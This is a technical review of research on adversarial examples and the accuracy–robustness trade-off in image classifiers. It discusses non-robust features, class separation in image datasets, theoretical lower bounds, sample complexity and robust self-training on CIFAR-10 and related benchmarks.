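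The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to change each training image until an ordinary network put it in a chosen wrong class, then labeled the image with that class. They chose the class at random in one version of the dataset and used the next class in the list in the other, so that every dog was labeled "frog". To a person, both datasets look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

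Networks trained on these images did surprisingly well on unmodified, correctly labelled test images. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, they reached 63.3% with random labels and 43.7% with next-class labels. On a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes, they reached 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% after ordinary training.

In the next-class version, a network that learned from what people can see in the images would call dogs frogs and get almost nothing right on the test set. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next class only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time.

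The changes that PGD makes to fool an ordinary network therefore contain patterns that help classify real photographs. This could also explain transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others, because networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Consistent with this, Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned best from the next-class images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

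These results support the first half of the premise about real data, that an attacker can reverse some of the predictive information in photographs. They don't establish the second half, that this information adds to what the robust features already provide. A non-robust feature could predict the label and still be redundant. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example where ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier because one feature is predictive and non-robust. Robust training ignores that feature and finds a classifier with perfect accuracy and robustness.

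### Objections and replies

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, along with replies in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*. The comments questioned the experiments and the definition of a feature.

One objection is that the mislabelled images may contain faint traces of robust features. For example, suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can change it by up to 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature starts out uncorrelated with them, but the attack can shift it slightly towards each assigned label, and a network can learn from that small correlation. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With the random labels, it scored 23.5% on the real CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%,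 but that is the ImageNet figure, and the matching CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. Robust features could therefore account for more of the result than his comparison suggests.

The next-class dataset avoids the problem because a perturbation of 0.1 can't turn a robust dog feature into a frog feature. Goh's classifier scored only 6.81% there, below chance, and he accepted that non-robust features probably explain most of the result from that dataset. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had created the next-class version for this reason.

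In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) accepted the experiments but showed that other adversarial examples behave differently. He searched for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still give the correct label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the target network 99.6% of the time and a newly trained one 52.1% of the time.

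Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations. The new network scored 2.5% on correctly labelled test images and 75.9% when he counted the next class as correct. It had learned from the visible content, so the perturbations contained almost nothing useful for classifying real images. He calls such adversarial examples "bugs", meaning flaws in one particular network.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Its images are nearly black or nearly white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white even when an attacker may change each pixel by 0.9. But when he trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network. Overfitting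 therefore caused all of the fragility, without any trade-off in the data.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed fixing the bugs would not be enough, because adversarial examples based on useful features would remain. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. Nakkiran's results are compatible with their narrower claim.

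They also argued that networks trained on next-class images rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, citing the 43.7% and 16.2% from their experiment. That result depends on the attack. When Nakkiran repeated their method with ℓ∞ perturbations, the network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the next class 40.4% of the time. Non-robust features helped in both experiments, but in Nakkiran's they had less influence than robust features.

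In another comment, Eric Wallace suggested that the results on the mislabelled datasets arise because the new network copies the old one through its labels, a process called distillation. He showed that networks can also learn from unperturbed images that another network has mislabelled. Engstrom and colleagues answered that copying can help a network classify new photographs only if the copied features predict the photographs' labels, which is what they had set out to show. For example, if a weak network calls a horse on grass a frog, a new network can learn from the mistake that green backgrounds go with frogs.

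The definition of a feature is harder to defend. Nakkiran points out that any robust feature can be turned into a non-robust one with the same value on all real data by changing the function's values on inputs that an attacker can reach but that never occur naturally. By this definition every dataset has useful, non-robust features, so their existence is not evidence about photographs in particular. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), also by Goh, gives a related construction that combines a useful, robust feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing. Their sum counts as useful and non-robust.

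Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is too loose, but argue that their experiments test something stricter. In the next-class dataset, an attack on Goh's combined feature would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so the new network would learn to associate it with the wrong class. Since the network they trained got 43.7% right, at least some of the reversed patterns must predict labels themselves. The experiment does not identify these patterns. Candidates include texture and fine, high-frequency detail, which Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed in their comment is enough on its own for networks to classify images.

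*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, notes that even the sceptical commentators replicated and extended the original findings. It suggests that people may miss these features because human eyesight is too coarse, or because the mind can't combine faint signals from across an image. On that view, a network that uses them isn't making a mistake, at least as long as nobody attacks it.

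### Tests with other training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They rebuilt images as Ilyas and colleagues had and used them to train networks by self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches. They then trained a simple classifier on top of each network and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieves on natural images.

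Li, Wang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy under every method they tried, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features kept 64.5% in ordinary classification but 14.1% with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and not truly useful.

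This is a reasonable objection to calling them real properties of objects, but it matters less for the trade-off. Standard accuracy measures only whether a classifier gives the right label, so a shortcut that works on new photographs raises it. Training without labels also does little to encourage a model to learn faint patterns that are useful mainly for predicting labels.

Li, Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust dataset had little robustness under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget, which is more damaging to the 2019 account than their other finding. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found the same with PGD. At 8/255, an adversarially trained network had 61.6% robust accuracy, while a network with ordinary training on the robust dataset had 2.0%. The original experiment used a much weaker attack. Its ℓ2 budget was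 0.25, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm about seven times as large.

### How many attacks use predictive features?

Crawford and colleagues also measured how common Nakkiran's bugs are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting weights and measured how much the perturbation changed their average output. The resulting score is near 1 if the perturbation changed that output about as much as swapping in a real image from the other class would, and near 0 if it exploited a flaw in the attacked network alone.

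For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at 3/255, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. PGD seems to exploit bugs mostly when the budget is too small for it to change predictive features. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues well at the budgets most researchers use, although PGD follows the gradient and may just be bad at finding bugs. The method also assumes that anything that fools all five networks is a property of the data. The networks share an architecture and a training method, so a flaw that this setup always produces would also look like a feature.

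In a second check with similar results, Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images, as they had during training. Of the images made with ordinary PGD at 16/255, 95.1% kept the attacker's label, compared with only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method, of which 85.7% went back to the correct label.

The distinction matters because removing each weakness seems to affect accuracy differently. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly. Earlier research had found that it makes networks somewhat more robust to small perturbations without lowering standard accuracy. Crawford and colleagues found that it mainly removes bugs, although some researchers had taken the earlier result as a sign that it teaches robust features. At a perturbation size of 3/255, SAM cut the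 share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 from 39.6% to 16.2%.

SAM did not make the predictive features harder to change. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change them was 0.013 for both ordinary and SAM-trained networks, and 0.051 after adversarial training. So it may be possible to fix bugs without losing accuracy, but SAM raised robust accuracy at 3/255 only from 3.7% to 7.5%. Most of the robustness that benchmarks measure seems to require the network to use different features, and that change would have to cause the accuracy loss if Tsipras and colleagues are right.

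Crawford and colleagues used the same score to find out why the robust dataset fails against stronger attacks. If bugs were the reason, most successful attacks should score near 0, but at a perturbation size of 8/255 only 9.6% scored below 0.1. The network had gone back to using non-robust features, even though its training images came from a robust network. They then used this new network to rebuild the images again. The results looked like those from an ordinary network and showed no visible trace of the labeled class.

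They conclude that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so nobody can filter a dataset to keep only the robust kind. The features a network learns depend on both the images and how the network processes them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. If superposition is the main cause, a different network could be more robust on the same data without losing accuracy.

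This makes it hard to test the second half of the premise by sorting features into robust and non-robust ones. The information that remains after an attack may or may not be enough to label every photograph, depending on how the classes are arranged in the space of images. Researchers can study that arrangement without asking which features any network has learned.

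## Whether accurate and robust classifiers exist for real images

If every picture of a cat is far enough from every picture of a dog, an attacker limited to small changes can't turn the two into the same image, and some classifier can label both correctly despite any such changes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images of different classes are to each other in four datasets. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the images.

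### Distances between the classes

A dataset is r-separated if any two images from different classes lie at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues used the ℓ∞ distance, the largest difference between two images in any single pixel value. For every training and test image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a part of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes.

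| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances are larger than 2ε, so an attacker can't make two images of different classes identical even by moving each of them by ε. On CIFAR-10, this holds for any ε below 0.106, or about 27/255. The budget for Restricted ImageNet is unusually small, but its distance of 0.180 is also well above 8/255, which is twice the 4/255 budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

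Yang and colleagues first set aside a few images from two of the datasets. SVHN contains one picture twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and a pair of very similar pictures, one of them mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet has three pictures that each appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance between differently labelled images is zero in both datasets.

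Leaving these images out is reasonable if the aim is to estimate achievable accuracy. The exclusion removed only three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, and a duplicate with two labels causes an error even without an attacker. But with them included, neither dataset is strictly r-separated, and a single pair of images can decide the result.

### A classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues proved that r-separation is enough for perfect accuracy and robustness. Suppose that one knows every image that can occur in each class. Give an image x a score for each class i:

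sᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest image of class i) / r

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score.

1. An unmodified image belongs to its own class, so its score for that class is 0. Its distance to any other class is at least 2r, so its other scores are at least 2.
2. By the triangle inequality, moving an image by some distance changes its distance to a class by at most that much. An attack smaller than r therefore changes each score by less than 1.
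3. After the attack, the score for the correct class is still below 1 and all the others are above 1. The classifier picks the correct class.

If CIFAR-10 photographs in general were as far apart as those in the training set, r would be 0.106. An attack with ε = 0.031 could then raise the correct class's score no higher than 0.29 and lower the other scores no lower than 1.71.

The scores are locally Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple (here 1/r) of the change in the image. Yang and colleagues estimated this multiple for networks trained on CIFAR-10. It averaged 426 after ordinary training and 26 after adversarial training, so adversarial training makes networks smoother.

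The theorem doesn't show how to build the classifier, because nobody has a list of all possible dog photographs. Using only the training images turns it into a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. The guarantee then fails, because a new photograph of a dog is usually some distance from every dog photograph in the training set.

### From the benchmark to all photographs

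The theorem applies to every image that can occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that any close pairs of images from different classes are too rare to show up in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should still be possible there.

A gap between differently labelled images mainly shows that a dataset has few near-duplicates. "A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" repeated its distance measurements with labels assigned at random. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST. Both are still above 2ε, twice the maximum perturbation size, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for these images even with random labels. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different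 label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones.

A sample from the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass this separation test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two examples will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, because the features are so noisy. An attacker with ε = 0.06 can close a gap of only 0.12. The sample is therefore extremely well separated, yet no classifier is both highly accurate and robust on the distribution it came from. The attacker only has to shift an example until it looks typical of the other class, not until it matches another example in the sample.

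Yang and colleagues object that this distribution isn't r-separated, because its bell curves overlap. They add that its trade-off requires ε to be at least 2r, whereas ε is much smaller than r in real data. However, they use r for two different quantities. It is half the distance between the class averages of a weak feature in the artificial distribution, but half the smallest distance between two images in the image datasets. The distance between images can be large even when the distance between class averages is tiny, as the sample of 50,000 shows.

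Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the test set to see whether ordinary architectures can represent a robust classifier for these images. A WideResNet reached 100.00% standard and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This shows that the network is large enough to fit those images robustly, but it could have memorised them.

With the usual split into training and test images, adversarial training gave a network of the same design 99.84% standard and about 93% robust accuracy on the training images, but 83.51% and 43.51% on the test images. A shortage of training data would explain this drop, but so would a distribution on which no classifier does well on both measures.

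### The minimum robust error

The smallest distance in a dataset depends on one pair of images, while the optimal transport bound that Bhagoji used accounts for how many images conflict. Two images from different classes conflict if they lie within 2ε of each other, because an attacker can then move both to the same point, as in the example of two classes on a line.

Suppose there are n images in each of two classes, and one matches up conflicting images so that no image appears in more than one pair. Every pair costs at least one error. If the largest possible matching has M pairs, then

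minimum robust error = M / (2n)

A classifier can achieve this minimum error, because accepting errors on M well-chosen images removes all the conflicts. For example, if the largest matching among 2,000 images per class had 100 pairs, every classifier would have a robust error of at least 2.5% on those images.

For whole distributions, optimal transport replaces matching. It rearranges the first class's distribution into the second's while minimizing the share of probability that moves more than 2ε. If that minimum share is C, the minimum robust error for two equally common classes is (1 − C)/2.

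Bhagoji calculated such bounds for two-class tasks from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images per class and ℓ2 attacks. At larger budgets, adversarially trained networks had error rates above the bounds. Yang and colleagues report that the bounds in this work and in a similar study by Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog are zero at typical budgets.

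This adds little to the distance measurements, because the bound is zero whenever no two images from different classes lie within 2ε. A bound from a sample also tends to be too low for the whole distribution, since the best classifier for a sample can exploit gaps that more data would fill. The sample of 50,000 from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would also give a bound of zero. A positive bound would prove that some errors on the measured images are unavoidable, but a bound of zero doesn't show whether errors on new images can be avoided.

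*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the method to more than two classes and to losses such as cross-entropy, which networks usually train on. Earlier bounds of this kind applied only to the error rate.

### Classifiers that are too simple

An accurate and robust classifier might exist but be more complex than the ones people train. Nakkiran explored this possibility in another 2019 paper, which Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, summarise. He gave a task on which every linear classifier satisfies

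robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error has to approach 100%. Nakkiran proposed that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that a richer set of classifiers could avoid the loss of accuracy.

A variation on Tsipras and colleagues' distribution shows how this can happen. Each of 10,000 features is exactly +1 or −1 and matches the label 51.5% of the time. As in the original, the sign of their average predicts the label correctly about 99.9% of the time, and an attacker with ε = 0.06 can reduce this accuracy to about 0.1%. A linear classifier that uses only a few features is harder to attack, but it does little better than guessing.

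A slightly more complex classifier rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 and then takes the average. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so the classifier's accuracy stays at 99.9% under attack. No classifier has a higher standard accuracy here, so the trade-off applies only to simpler classifiers. The two classes aren't r-separated, because any combination of +1s and −1s can occur in both. Separation is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. In the original distribution, rounding can't remove the attack because the weak features take continuous values.

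Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke linked a neural network's robustness to its size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They considered n training examples with d input values each and noisy labels. If a model with p parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, its output must change by at least roughly √(nd/p) per unit of change in the input, for typical kinds of model and well-spread data. Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, although about n may be enough to fit them at all.

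CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The nearest-neighbour version of Yang and colleagues' classifier stores exactly this many numbers, because it keeps every training image. The real requirement may be lower, because neighbouring pixels are similar and photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The theorem is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training fails on small networks. But it shows only that a model can be too small to fit the data smoothly, so a large enough model could still be fragile on new images.

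Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs in distributionally adversarial training*, asked whether a trade-off remains with unlimited data and computing power. Unlike the usual attacker, theirs may move some inputs far and others hardly at all, as long as the whole distribution stays within a fixed distance of the original. They minimised λ · standard loss + loss under attack, and varied λ to trace the best achievable combinations of the two losses.

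Even with unlimited data, a trade-off appears in linear regression, in linear classifiers for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, and in networks where only the last layer is trained, so a shortage of examples isn't the cause. But all three cases restrict the model, so we can't tell from these results alone whether a more flexible model would avoid the trade-off.

### A trade-off that remains for every classifier

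With bell-shaped classes and the usual attacker, one can show that a more flexible model would not help. Let the two classes be equally common, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The attacker may move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, where ε is less than the length of μ. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the most robust classifier, noting that Bhagoji and others had already found similar formulas. It outputs the sign of h·x, where

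h = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ

and τ is the number for which τ times the length of h equals ε. (I is the identity matrix, so τI adds the same amount to the variance in every direction.) A short argument shows that no other classifier is equally robust.

1. Consider an attacker who moves every input by τh against its label. This uses exactly the budget ε.
2. The class means are now μ − τh and its negative. By the definition of h, μ − τh equals Σh.
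3. The best classifier for two such classes multiplies the inverse of Σ by the class mean, which gives h. Any classifier that disagrees with the sign of h·x on more than a negligible share of inputs makes more errors against this attack.
4. For the classifier h·x itself, this attack is the worst one allowed. Its robust error is therefore the lowest possible, and any classifier with the same robust error is practically identical to it.

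Without an attacker, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ. They point in the same direction as h only if the variance is the same in every direction in which the class means differ. Otherwise, the most robust classifier has lower standard accuracy than the Bayes classifier.

For example, suppose the first of two features has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.5 and variance 0.04. The Bayes classifier gives the second feature 12.5 times the weight of the first. It has 99.6% standard accuracy but 29.5% robust accuracy at ε = 0.694. The most robust classifier at the same ε weights the two features almost equally and has 92.7% standard and 69.5% robust accuracy.

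Kumano proved that adversarial training can reach this optimum in linear transformers, a simplified version of the transformer network. The network receives labelled, unmodified examples of a new task and then classifies an attacked input without changing its weights. As the numbers of training tasks and examples per task grow, its robust error approaches the minimum for any classifier. The proof assumes at least one layer for each distinct variance among the directions in which the means differ, but a two-layer network came close to the minimum in a simulation with ten such variances.

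If there are at least two such variances, the adversarially trained transformer loses standard accuracy even with unlimited data. The model is flexible enough and the training finds the best robust classifier, so for a given ε the drop in accuracy comes from the data distribution. Ordinary training instead leaves robust error above the minimum, even with unlimited data.

Kumano also tested more conventional six-layer transformers on two-class tasks made from photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The theorem doesn't explain these losses, because photographs don't follow bell curves and nobody knows the best possible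 accuracy on them.

### How far the robust boundary moves

Morris and colleagues allow much more general distributions and ask how much the best classifier has to change to become robust. They compare the Bayes classifier with the classifier that has the lowest robust error, and place no limit on the complexity of either. Each classifier divides the space of images into two regions, one for each class. They prove a bound on how far any point in one classifier's region for a class can be from the other classifier's region for that class, within any bounded part of the space. This distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth.

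The proof shows where the two rates come from. Suppose the robust classifier assigns class B to a point that lies a distance D inside the region where A is more common. One could reassign a ball around that point from B to A.

This change helps more as D grows, because A becomes more common further from the Bayes boundary. But an attacker can now push examples of B into the ball from just outside it. These examples occupy a shell of width 2ε, and for a ball of radius R in d dimensions, the shell has about 2εd/R times the volume of the ball.

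If the boundary has corners, R may have to be as small as about D/2. The benefit of changing the robust classifier would then exceed the cost if D were larger than roughly √(dε). But the robust classifier is already the best possible, so D can be at most roughly √(dε). Near a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits, and the limit on D becomes roughly dε.

The theorem assumes that there are two classes with continuous densities, and that every possible image has a positive probability density in at least one of them. It also assumes that the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. These conditions exclude r-separated classes, which have a gap between them where no images occur. Yang et al. and Morris et al. therefore make incompatible assumptions about images.

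The bound limits how far the boundary moves, and the resulting loss of accuracy can be much smaller than that movement. For example, suppose two classes follow bell curves of standard deviation 1 centred at −1 and 1, with 70% of examples in the first class. At ε = 0.1, the best boundary moves by 0.047, but standard accuracy falls by only about 0.02 percentage points, because the two classes are almost equally common near the original boundary. At ε = 0.2, the boundary moves by 0.106 and accuracy falls by about 0.11 points.

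With many features, moving the boundary a small distance can instead greatly reduce accuracy. In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, a classifier that outputs +1 whenever the average of the weak features is above 0 is about 99.9% accurate. Raising the threshold to 0.06 moves the boundary by an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.06, but the classifier then outputs −1 for nearly every example and its accuracy falls to about 50%.

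The theorem is also compatible with the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved, partly because a boundary can stay close to the Bayes boundary while the accuracy changes a great deal. Morris and colleagues describe that trade-off as one among linear classifiers and contrast it with their own result for flexible ones, but it holds for every classifier. The two results also concern different values of ε. Morris and colleagues keep the distribution fixed and describe what happens as ε shrinks towards zero, while the trade-off requires ε to be at least twice the mean of a weak feature. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to the distribution in the trade-off proof, because the strong feature takes only two values and so has no continuous density.

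The bound gives little information about photographs at ordinary perturbation budgets. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, √(dε) is about 10 and dε is about 96, but two images can't be more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance. Unless the remaining constants are very small, the theorem doesn't limit how far the boundary can move.

Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets, which assumes that both classes have positive density throughout the region they study. The number of examples must grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), because the sample must be dense enough to locate the boundary everywhere. Ignoring constants, that is more than 10^6,900 images for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. A classifier that uses regularities in photographs could need far fewer.

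## Why robust classifiers need more training data

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, researchers may not have enough labelled images to find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes many more.

### Learning from a single example

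The task has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has d features:

x = yθ + noise

Here θ is a vector of d numbers that the learner doesn't know, and its Euclidean length is √d. The noise is independent across features, and its standard deviation σ in each feature is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5, and every number in θ is +1 or −1. The learner takes one example, multiplies it by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but most of the noise cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 features, so its standard accuracy is above 99.9%.

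An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.5 can exploit every weight, including the part that is noise. This lowers the margin for the correct label by about 20,300, but the average margin is only 10,000, so robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging several examples makes the weights less noisy. With 5 examples, robust accuracy is a little over half, and with 10 it is above 99%.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that roughly ε²√d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy when ε is at most 1/4. They also proved that with fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. The argument for this lower limit runs as follows:

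1. Before seeing any data, the learner knows only that the numbers in θ come from a bell curve centred at zero. After a few noisy examples, the learner's best guess of θ is still close to zero.
2. As far as the learner can tell, new examples of class +1 are centred at this guess and new examples of class −1 at its negative, with the same spread.
3. An attacker subtracts the guess from every +1 example and adds it to every −1 example. If no number in the guess is larger than ε, the budget allows this.
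4. Both classes are now centred at zero, so the learner has no way to tell them apart.

This attack works because the learner is uncertain about θ, so more data solve the problem. In the example above, a learner who knew θ could build a classifier that is almost perfect with or without the attack. In the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, however, accuracy and robustness conflict even for a learner who knows every probability.

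The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task where every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature needs only one example. Pixels in MNIST images are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images it needed for robustness. The layer made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

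Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

The need for more data helps explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why standard accuracy falls. A learner with too little data for a robust classifier could still have enough for an accurate one, and adversarial training only adds correctly labelled examples.

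### How correct labels can increase the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that correctly labelled extra data can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, even when the learner can represent a perfect model.

Suppose that the correct output is a weighted sum of two uncorrelated features with true weights (1, 0), so the second feature is irrelevant. The second feature varies more, with an average square of 9 compared with 1 for the first. If the learner uses weights (w₁, w₂), the average squared error on new inputs is

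standard error = 1 · (w₁ − 1)² + 9 · w₂²

When several choices of weights fit the training data, the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

1. At first, the training data contain no information about either weight. The learner picks (0, 0), and the error is 1.
2. Someone adds the input (1, 1) with its correct output, 1. The weights must now add up to 1, and the shortest choice is (0.5, 0.5).
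3. The error is now 0.25 + 9 · 0.25 = 2.5.

The new example doesn't show which feature matters, so the learner splits the weight between them. The weight it wrongly puts on the second feature causes a large error because that feature varies so much. If both features varied equally, the same example would have reduced the error from 1 to 0.5. Another example that isn't a multiple of (1, 1) would determine both weights and bring the error to zero.

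The added input in this example is not a perturbed version of an earlier one, but *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) had already given an example with perturbations. In that example, the correct output follows a staircase that is flat around each whole number and then jumps to the next step. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, where the staircase lies on a straight line.

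With 40 examples, ordinary training finds roughly this line, which is accurate on almost every input. Robust training has to make the curve flat around each training example, so the curve bends a lot and does badly on the whole numbers missing from the training set. With 25,000 examples, the training set contains all the whole numbers, and robust training gives lower error on unperturbed inputs than ordinary training does. If the staircase is flat, so that the correct output is always the same, robust training helps at every sample size.

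Robust training can lower accuracy when the robust function is more complicated than one that classifies nearly all ordinary inputs correctly. The loss function in these examples has no misleading local minima, so poor optimisation isn't the cause.

Raghunathan and colleagues point to a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both labelled 100% of the training images correctly, and the adversarially trained network did so even under attack. On unmodified test images, the ordinary network scored 95.2% and the adversarially trained one scored 87.3%, so the loss of accuracy appears only on new images.

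### Robust self-training

In the staircase example, the missing information is mostly about which inputs occur, and unlabelled data can provide that. Robust self-training uses them as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both collections, using unmodified and attacked versions of the images.

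The labels from the ordinary network are usually right, and they keep the new network's predictions close to the ordinary network's on ordinary images. In the example with two features, unlabelled inputs show that the second feature varies more. The learner still has to fit the input (1, 1), so the weights must add up to 1. Among such weights, it now picks those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the old model's, which are all zero. It therefore minimises w₁² + 9w₂², which gives (0.9, 0.1). The error is 0.1, compared with 1 before the extra example and 2.5 with the shortest weights.

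Raghunathan and colleagues proved a general version for linear regression without noise. They assumed unlimited unlabelled inputs and perturbations that never change the correct output. A model trained with robust self-training then has a standard error no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its standard error.

They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from the web and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All the networks in the table are WideResNet-28-10s. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under attack.

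| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images improved both kinds of accuracy. The network in the last row uses the method from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019). It appears to be the network that RobustBench lists at 59.53% under AutoAttack, so these robust accuracies, measured with PGD, are probably a few points too high.

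A fair estimate of the remaining accuracy loss requires comparing networks trained on the same images. Without unlabelled images, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 points. With them, robust self-training is 4.6 points less accurate than ordinary self-training. Using eleven times as many images therefore reduced the loss by about two fifths.

The extra images may not account for all of the improvement from robust self-training. Its loss also puts half its weight on unmodified images, which by itself raised standard accuracy but lowered robust accuracy in an experiment by Tsipras and colleagues. Robust self-training raised robust accuracy by 12.7 points, so the extra images must have helped.

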